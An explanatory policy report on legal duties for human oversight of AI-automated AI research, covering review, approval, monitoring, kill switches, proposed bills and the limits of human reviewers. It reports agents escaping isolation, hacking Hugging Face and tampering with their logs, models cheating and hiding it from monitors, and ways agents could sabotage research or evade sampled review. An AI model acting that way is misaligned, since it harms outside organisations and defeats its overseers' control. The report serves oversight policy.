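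Using AI to speed up government also risks harming large numbers of people before anyone with authority notices. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automated a check that officials had made by hand, and estimated people's fortnightly incomes from annual averages. It demanded about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people before the government stopped it in 2019. The calculation was far simpler than a language model's. The scheme failed because the government removed the officials who would have questioned individual cases, while appeals continued at human speed.

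Chan and colleagues propose several safeguards for government AI. Agencies could buy only systems that follow the law, or publish specifications for how their systems should behave. The government could also buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between its branches. Courts, legislatures and public auditors would need tools as good as the ministries', preferably at the same time, because otherwise ministries could issue orders faster than courts can review them. The tools should also keep some steps slow so that officials have time to refuse an unlawful order.

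## What a human oversight requirement could require

Even a government that can act quickly needs a rule that specifies what people at companies have to do. A requirement to "keep a human in the loop" is too vague to enforce, because it could mean that an engineer reads every line of AI-written code or that an executive signs a form once a year.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to make training more efficient. The agent proposes a new way to choose which examples to use most often in training. It tests the idea on several small models and finds that they reach the same scores with 5% less computing power. It then merges the change into the code that will train the company's next frontier model, and no person has read that code.

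At least six kinds of legal duty could apply to this change. Lawmakers could design each in many ways, and the table gives one plausible version of each.

| Duty | Who acts | On what information | When | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of individual changes | A qualified employee who did not run the agent | The code, the original test results and the agent's logs | Before each merge | Merging without a sign-off, or signing off without examining the evidence |
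| Approval gate | A board committee, outside body or regulator | A risk assessment or safety case for the next model | Before the company trains the model or uses it internally | Starting without approval, or departing from the approved plan |
| Monitoring with authority to stop | A monitoring team or outside inspector | Live records of what agents do and how much computing power they use | Continuously | Missing logs, an ignored alarm or a stop control that doesn't work |
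| Named responsible person | A senior executive | Internal reports and audits | At fixed intervals and before major decisions | Appointing nobody, certifying something false or failing to take reasonable care |
| Limit on speed or unsupervised work | The company, with a regulator checking | The dates when each model was in use, or records of who led each task | During a waiting period or over a reporting period | Using a model too early or exceeding the permitted share |
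| Ban without approval | A regulator | An application describing the research and its safeguards | Before the research begins | Doing the research without approval, even if nothing goes wrong |

### Reviewing individual changes

The most direct requirement would bar the agent from merging the change until a person had approved it. The reviewer would read the code, compare the reported results with the original logs and perhaps repeat one of the small experiments. The reviewer would also check whether the new selection of training examples leaves out material that teaches the model to behave safely, since a change that makes training cheaper can also make the model more dangerous.

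Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe the kinds of sabotage a reviewer would look for. An agent with goals its makers did not intend could hide harmful goals in training data it generates, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when grading other models. They therefore want companies to thoroughly understand the "safety-critical details" of how they train and test their models, and not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust them. By that standard, a second agent's approval of the merge would not normally be enough.

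A law would have to define which changes need a human reviewer. With tens of thousands of agents working in a single company, requiring a person to approve every corrected typo would have no benefit. Clymer and colleagues count training processes, the design of safeguards and experiments that evaluate risk as safety-critical. The agent's change would count because it alters how the company trains its next model. A change to how the company stores its logs might not, even though it could make later misbehaviour harder to find. A narrow definition would also give hurried staff a reason to describe a change as routine.

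### Approval before training or internal use

An approval gate would let the agent merge its change, but the company could not start the training run until the approver agreed. The approver would see the change as one item, probably among thousands, in the plan for the next model. The law would also need a rule for changes made after approval. Otherwise a company could get approval for one training run and then let its agents turn it into a different one.

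Lawmakers would have to choose when to require approval. Before training, nobody can test the model, so the approver has to rely on predictions based on smaller models. Before internal deployment, the company can test the model, but by then someone could steal it, or it could escape during the tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation that would cover both stages. They include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and independent testing backed by government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

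In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. If the law also required one partway through a run, the company would have to take account of what the half-trained model could already do. For the agent's change, a safety case might have to establish four claims:

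1. The change does what the agent reported, because staff repeated the tests.
2. Its effects on small models also hold at full size, because trials at several sizes show a consistent pattern.
3. It does not weaken the model's safety training, because models trained with and without it behave equally well in safety tests.
4. Staff would notice a problem during the run and could return to an earlier saved version of the model.

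The argument works only if all four claims are true. If the company is 95% confident in each and the possible errors are independent, it should be only about 81% confident in the whole case. A regulator would need to decide in advance whether that is enough.

A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the company. If nobody has tested whether the small-model results hold at full size, the run can't go ahead. A government that had to prove danger would be in a much weaker position. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told followers that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft from October that would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. The agent's merge would never meet that standard, because the model it affects does not exist yet.

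Britain has required safety cases offshore since the early 1990s, in response to an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform that killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must have a safety case accepted by the regulator before they can run an installation. But preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. The Royal Air Force had one for the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that it had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

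### Monitoring with authority to stop

Under a monitoring duty, the agent's change would go through unless something looked wrong. The company would keep a record of the agent's instructions, experiments and chip use. If the agent had permission to use 50 chips and used 500, an alarm would sound, and someone would have the authority to pause the agent and undo the merge.

Clymer and colleagues recommend tools that can detect serious misuse of computing power, such as an unauthorised training run or a large amount of work on defeating the company's safeguards. They also want companies to have a plan to restrict agents' access when something suspicious happens and to shut the agents down if necessary. The tools have to work against agents that are trying to evade them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents can be trusted.

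The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a working way to slow them down, suspend them or turn them off, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on 23 July.

A shutdown switch doesn't help if nobody knows when to use it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their test environment in July, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A useful monitoring duty would therefore specify who must watch the systems, who may stop the work without asking a superior, and how quickly they must respond to an alarm.

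Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its earlier work. If staff discovered a flaw in the new training method 60 days into a 90-day run, they might have to throw away two months of computing. Many people would hesitate to stop the run at that point, which is a reason to combine monitoring with a check before the run starts.

### A named responsible person

The responsible executive would probably never hear about this merge. The law would require the executive to set up a reasonable system for catching dangerous changes and to answer for its failures. This would prevent every employee from assuming that someone else is checking the changes made by thousands of agents.

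Financial law has two versions of this duty. Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their company's accounts personally, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. In British banking, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise those who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

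The British version fits AI research better, because an executive can honestly certify that a training run is safe after doing almost nothing to check. Neither version helps much if the executive has only summaries written by the same AI agents.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would make individual employees liable as well. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and would penalise people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). In the example, however, no employee disabled anything. If an agent switched off a safeguard without instructions, prosecutors might have nobody to charge unless the law also made someone responsible for the agent's conduct.

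### Limits on speed or unsupervised work

A waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, would delay the use of a new model to develop later ones. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow, according to The Straits Times. But an agent running on last year's model could propose a training change at any time, even one that a new model would have to wait to propose, and nobody would have to read it.

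A mandatory wait is useful because it slows the feedback loop and gives people time to examine each model. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 210. If automation later cuts the building time to 30 days, the 90-day wait would keep the cycle at 120 days, the same length as before the law, while the 14-day wait would let it fall to 44.

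Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and argued that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In the example with a 90-day wait, new models would arrive no more often than they do today, when there is no wait. Yoon could still be right, because each new model might be a much larger improvement than the last, and older models would keep doing research during the wait. A company could also avoid the wait by updating one model every week and never calling it new, so the law would have to define how much change makes a new model.

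The other kind of limit is a cap on how much of the research AI may lead. In August, Anthropic rated 26% of its research and development as AI-led. If the cap were 20%, the company could comply by having people lead more of the important work. It could also add 30 trivial tasks led by people to every 100 existing tasks, which would reduce the AI-led share to 26 in 130, or exactly 20%. Weighting tasks by computing power would make this harder, but would give too little weight to small changes with large effects. The agent's merge is an example, because its trials used little computing power and the result would shape an entire frontier model.

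### The 2024 red line

The strictest approach bans AI systems from improving themselves without human approval. The best-known version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule also covered creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so a company could not avoid it by having its agents improve a successor instead of themselves.

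The agent's change would probably cross this line, because it helps build a more capable model and nobody approved it. It is harder to say what would have made the change acceptable. If the researcher had clicked "approve" without doing any of the work, the agent would have had approval but arguably no assistance. The researcher did choose the goal, though, which might count as assistance, since the statement does not specify how much is enough. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful human approval also remain unclear.

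The words "be able to" also mean that a company would have to remove agents' technical permission to merge changes, because a written policy telling them not to would not meet the standard. The red line has no legal force, but lawmakers could base a law on its wording if they defined "approval" and "assistance".

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna's proposal comes closest to turning the red line into American law. Stan reports that it would ban recursive self-improvement, as well as any change a model makes on its own to its main goals, containment or shutdown controls. Both would stay illegal until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity.

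The plan combines this ban with several of the other duties. The agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and audit frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for kill switches, sealed test environments and air gaps, which physically separate computers from the internet. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

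Whether the law would cover the agent's merge depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. A person set the agent's goal, and the agent changed the training of a later model. A company could argue that this was ordinary AI-assisted research and that the loop would exist only if the new model improved its own successor without being asked. If the agency accepted that argument, most research at today's level of automation would fall outside the ban. If it rejected the argument, companies might need approval for work they already do every day. The company would need a licence to train the next model in either case, so the licence requirement is the more dependable part of the proposal.

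Khanna told CNBC in late September that he intended to introduce the plan as a bill. He does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, but he has continued to campaign for its main ideas. At an informal hearing reported on 4 December, he recalled his principles for a treaty with China, including a global pause on recursive self-improvement, mandatory kill switches and mandatory auditing, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He also acknowledged that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon under President Trump.

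### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and introduced a bill. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but his press release that day called the legislation "forthcoming".

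The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve models once the pause ends.

The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. The Standard describes a narrower definition in the House bill, which covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Both definitions also include any system that could disempower humanity. A model that matches people at many kinds of office work but surpasses them at few could be illegal under the summary's definition and legal under the House bill's.

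The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Congress could therefore prolong it for years by giving the department too little money to fully staff itself.

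After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist.

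Much of the agent's work might remain legal during the pause. Training a small test model with 1 billion adjustable numbers on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, using the rule of thumb of six operations per number per token. This is roughly 80,000 times below the threshold. An agent running on a model already in public use could therefore propose and test the change, but the company could not use it to train a frontier model. When the pause ended, the company might have months of saved improvements to apply at once. The bill also restricts systems that could help create superintelligence, and if that restriction covered the agent, the tests would be illegal too.

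Both versions were still in committee when last reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to make a pause and a ban their priority from the first day of the new Congress.

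### When the duties should begin

Lawmakers also have to decide how much automation should trigger these duties. "Bare Minimum Mitigations" ties its four recommendations to two thresholds. The recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper's authors include researchers from Chinese universities and Western safety organisations.

A company would reach Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It meets this test if it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should understand the safety-critical details of its own research and be able to detect serious misuse of computing power.

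The definition sounds abstract, but a company can estimate it. If AI multiplies a company's output by m, giving up AI costs a share of output equal to:

$$1-\frac{1}{m}$$

If output is proportional to the number of staff, laying off half of them cuts output by 50%. The company therefore crosses the threshold when m is above 2. The median estimate in Anthropic's March 2026 poll was about 4, which would mean a 75% loss of output, and even half that estimate would put the company exactly at the threshold. Real teams duplicate some of each other's work, so losing half the staff may reduce output by less than 50%, which would make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic may well have crossed Threshold One, though an informal poll is weak evidence for deciding when a legal duty begins.

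A company reaches Threshold Two when its agents could achieve catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The paper defines "little" as less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run, so the threshold could cover projects much larger than any so far.

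By that point, companies should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. Their security should also be good enough to stop AI systems from copying themselves outside the company, and to stop insiders or well-resourced attackers from stealing the software. A leaked system is more dangerous at this stage because it could keep improving afterward. Clymer and colleagues add that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

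These recommendations would help people oversee the agent's merge, but they would not require anyone to approve it. The paper describes its thresholds as communication tools that bind nobody. According to the paper, most of the safety practices also need more than two years of preparation. If a law required no work until a company crossed a threshold, most of the practices would therefore not be ready for about two years afterward. Lawmakers could avoid this delay by requiring companies to start preparing now and to finish before they cross the threshold.

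### What EU law already requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

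Article 14 of the EU AI Act would be a good model for a review duty, but it does not cover AI research. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, but not automated AI research. The Act also exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a system reaches the market or enters use. Article 14 would not require anyone to review the agent's merge, even after the delayed rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027.

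The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models come closer. They apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the House bill. Companies can sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including the risk that people lose the ability to direct, change or shut it down. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider.

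Two commitments in the code resemble duties in the table. A signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it judges the serious risks acceptable, which is a kind of approval gate. It must also assign responsibility for those risks to suitable senior people. But the signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them, so no outside body has to agree before a training run begins.

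How far the code applies inside a company depends on what the company does with the model. A company that develops a model for the European market must start assessing its risks during training. A model that never leaves the company is much less certain to be covered. The Act's introductory text suggests that the rules do not apply to models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an agent that designs a commercial model's training is essential to that product, but the text does not settle this.

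If the company in the example has signed the code and plans to sell its next model in Europe, it has to consider whether the new training method changes the model's risks, but it does not have to make anyone read the agent's code before merging it.

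## Whether people can oversee automated research

These duties assume that someone can carry them out. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. An overseer therefore needs time to examine the work and enough knowledge to judge it. The overseer must also be independent of the people who want it approved, and able to stop it. Time to examine the work seems to be the first of these to run short at companies that have handed much of their programming to AI.

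### More work than people can review

The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a package of code changes that colleagues usually review before adding it to the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

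The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. AI reviewers made up most of the difference:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

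The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that reversed earlier changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem. In AI research, a flaw may stay hidden for longer, for example because it affects a model that the company has not trained yet.

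Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. For each thousand lines of AI-assisted code, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments in mid-2026 as in early 2024, before AI agents were common. The figure for code without detectable AI use was 46%, so reviewers were paying less attention to both kinds of code. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that submit changes in bulk.

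Even these figures may overstate how much independent checking happens. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research finding that the people who "review" AI-written code are often the ones steering the agent that wrote it.

Frontier companies have the same problem on a larger scale. If 1,000 people worked full-time supervising the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, each person would have 30 agents and could spend 16 minutes of an eight-hour day on each.

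A law that required a person to review every change would therefore mostly lead people to approve changes without examining them properly. Lawmakers could instead require companies to measure how quickly their reviewers can examine changes properly, and to keep agents from changing safety-critical code any faster. Companies should also report how many reviews produced written findings, because a count of approvals alone would have made the reviewers at the software company look more productive than ever.

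### What a sample can catch

A company that can't review everything can review a random sample. Suppose reviewers examine a fraction f of all changes and notice a fault in a change they examine with probability d. They then catch any particular fault with probability fd. If there are k faults in separate changes, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, the probability of catching at least one is:

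$$1-(1-fd)^k$$

If reviewers examine 2% of changes and notice half the faults in them, they have a 1% chance of catching any given fault. Their chance of catching at least one is about 10% if there are 10 faults and 63% if there are 100. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 10, they would have to examine about half of all changes.

Reviewers who catch one fault can also miss many others. With a 1% chance of catching each fault, they would find one of 100 faults on average and leave 99 in the code. If the code has a single, dangerous fault, they would have a 1% chance of finding it.

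The formula fails when faults are correlated, which is likely when copies of the same model write most of the code. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reviewers always recognise a certain type of fault and a 50% chance that they never do. On average they still notice half, but their chance of catching at least one of 100 such faults falls from 63% to 43%, and it can't exceed 50% however many faults there are. If all 100 faults are in the same change, the chance is about 2%, because the reviewers probably won't examine that change. An agent that could predict which changes people would examine could put its faults elsewhere.

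The one advantage of correlated faults is that a reviewer who finds one can search for others like it and may find many.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how careful a company is, but it is unlikely to stop a single act of sabotage. A law could require people to review every change in a narrow safety-critical category and a random sample of the rest. Someone outside the research team should choose the sample, and the law should require a wider search whenever reviewers find a serious fault.

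### Approving work without understanding it

More time does not help a reviewer who can't follow the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that people need to check it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't use AI. They were not significantly faster on average. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem with industrial automation in 1983, observing that operators who rarely run a process by hand lose the skills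 they need when the automation fails.

Current measures of automation do not show whether anyone understands the work. Under Epoch AI's definition of AI-led work, for example, a person could supervise the work by looking only at the results.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with "comprehension audits". The process resembles a thesis defence:

1. Outside auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and study its code, experiments and history.
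2. They call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes. The researchers can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.
3. For every important part of the design, code and research process, at least one person must show a thorough understanding. The team must also be familiar with the results and how it analysed them.
4. If the team fails, the company can't release or internally use any system that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

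The team would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands, because otherwise no team could pass.

A fairly small number of random audits could reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If teams could not explain 25% of their work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that failures are independent, so the auditors would also have to look for warning signs, such as a sudden drop in review comments.

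No frontier company has tried comprehension audits. Qualified auditors are scarce, and a team could understand its work perfectly and still be wrong about whether it is safe. The idea is still useful for rules that require human review, because it offers a way to test whether reviewers understood what they signed. A reviewer who approves a change should be able to explain it later without help from AI.

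### Automation bias

Competent reviewers may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

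In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on human oversight. He examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argues that oversight requirements can make a flawed system look acceptable, and that the agency that chose it can then blame the person who was supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

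Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. A company that automates AI research could plant faults in its agents' work and measure how many its reviewers catch. If they caught only 30%, the company could not count their approval as a strong safeguard. It could then improve the reviews or give the agents less freedom.

Making reviewers accountable may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a reviewer with 16 minutes for each agent can't check much more, so the law should hold the company responsible for giving reviewers enough time.

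### Where human judgement still helps

Adding a person does not always improve a decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than both when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI when the AI was better. People and AI tended to do badly together on decisions, and better on creating text or other content.

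These experiments measured average performance, and most involved ordinary tasks such as classifying images or making forecasts. Oversight of AI research is meant to catch the rare change that an AI system has been hiding, and a person might notice it even if they are worse than the system at judging most changes. Even so, the results suggest that companies should use human reviewers mainly for work that people do better than AI.

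Choosing what to study and recognising when an experiment has failed still seem to belong in that category. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits per project and additional computing power. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

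The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and used less than half their model credits.

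The agents also received dozens of rounds of AI review, none of which recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Better criticism alone would not have saved these projects, because somebody would still have had to reject the approach and make the agents start again.

The study covers only two papers, and the authors knew AI had written the work they graded. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have released stronger models since. A partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

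OpenAI's data also suggest that people still contribute a good deal. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

A fall in that figure could mean that agents need less help, or that people have stopped noticing when agents need it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can also intervene because the output looks wrong, without understanding the code. A law should therefore not treat a certain number of interventions as proof of oversight. It could instead list the choices where agents perform worst, such as whether the evidence justifies using a new training method, and require human approval for them. The list could be updated as models improve.

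### Independence

The researcher who directs an agent usually understands its work best, but also has a reason to approve it. Internal auditors may face pressure from managers who want to release a model on time, and outside auditors may depend on the company, as Arthur Andersen did on Enron.

A company can also be too generous when it assesses itself. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. As an outsider, METR could find these serious problems without proving that the models were dangerous.

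An auditor's independence can conflict with their understanding of a company, since an outsider needs months to learn how it works. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors, as the nuclear regulator does with its inspectors, and excluding anyone who contributed to the work being audited. Within a company, a reviewer should not report to a manager whose deadline depends on the reviewer's approval, and should be able to raise disagreements with someone outside the research team.

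### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it needed to. The company was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, which were set up to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents built a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

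Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) of METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The public therefore knew about the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its agents. If the discovery took nearly two weeks, as Senator Sanders says, the agents got out several days before the attack began.

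These agents wrote too much for anyone to supervise them by reading everything. At one message a minute, a person would need about 146 eight-hour days to read 70,000 messages. But agents working in isolation should have exchanged no messages, so an automatic alarm could have flagged the problem at the first one.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In late July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

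Besides a stop button, the law should therefore require alarms for simple violations, such as contact between isolated agents or any connection to the internet. Companies should store activity records where agents can't change them, and agents should stop automatically if monitoring fails. Hugging Face's early discovery also suggests that every frontier company needs a staffed emergency contact that outsiders can reach.

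Reporting deadlines would not have solved the problem, because a 72-hour limit that starts when a company learns of an incident does not help the company learn of it sooner. Regulators could also record how long each incident went undiscovered, and require changes at companies where that time is too long.

### Using AI to watch AI

Since people can't follow tens of thousands of agents, companies increasingly use other AI models to monitor them. AI agents are easier to monitor than people in some ways. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that agents leave detailed logs, often including written reasoning, and that companies can watch them continuously, which would be unacceptable with employees. An AI monitor can read all the logs and send only suspicious cases to a person.

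But even a small error rate can produce a lot of work. Suppose 30,000 agents each complete ten pieces of work a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Staff would get 300 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, these would take 75 hours, a full day's work for nine or ten people. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1%, the company would need more than 90 people. Tired staff might start dismissing alarms, or managers might make the monitor less sensitive.

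The monitor may also share the agents' blind spots, as it may have in Anthropic's August safety experiment, where both ran on the same model. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes. Researchers have also proposed methods for supervising systems more capable than their overseers, such as having AI models criticise each other's answers for a human judge. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier company using such a method in production.

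OpenAI's main safeguard for its planned automated researcher is to have other models read its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* reports this, based on an interview with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning can help people oversee it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) tested monitors on a model that cheated at coding tasks. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers also trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intentions.

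Models may leave out important reasons even without such training. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one to reach its answer.

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may not apply today. But Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. Written reasoning could become less informative as companies train models to think more briefly, or if they adopt designs that do more of the thinking in numbers people can't read.

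A monitoring duty should therefore require evidence that monitoring still works for each new model. Companies could provide this evidence by running the sabotage tests that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose before giving a model more freedom. They would need to run the tests both with and without letting the monitors read the model's reasoning. Companies should also have to disclose any training that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, since this can teach it to hide misbehaviour. If the monitors' success rate fell below a fixed level, the company would have to restrict what its agents could do without human approval. It would then have to slow its agents to the speed of its human reviewers until it had better monitors.

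## Checking that companies and countries comply

A power meter at a data centre can help show whether the chips inside are training a model. To enforce a human oversight requirement, a regulator also needs evidence that someone read the code an AI agent added to the training run, understood it and was free to reject it. The meter can't provide that evidence, and a company can fake much of it.

### Evidence that a person approved the work

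Four kinds of record would help a regulator most:

| Record | What it can show | How a company could fake it | What could expose the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
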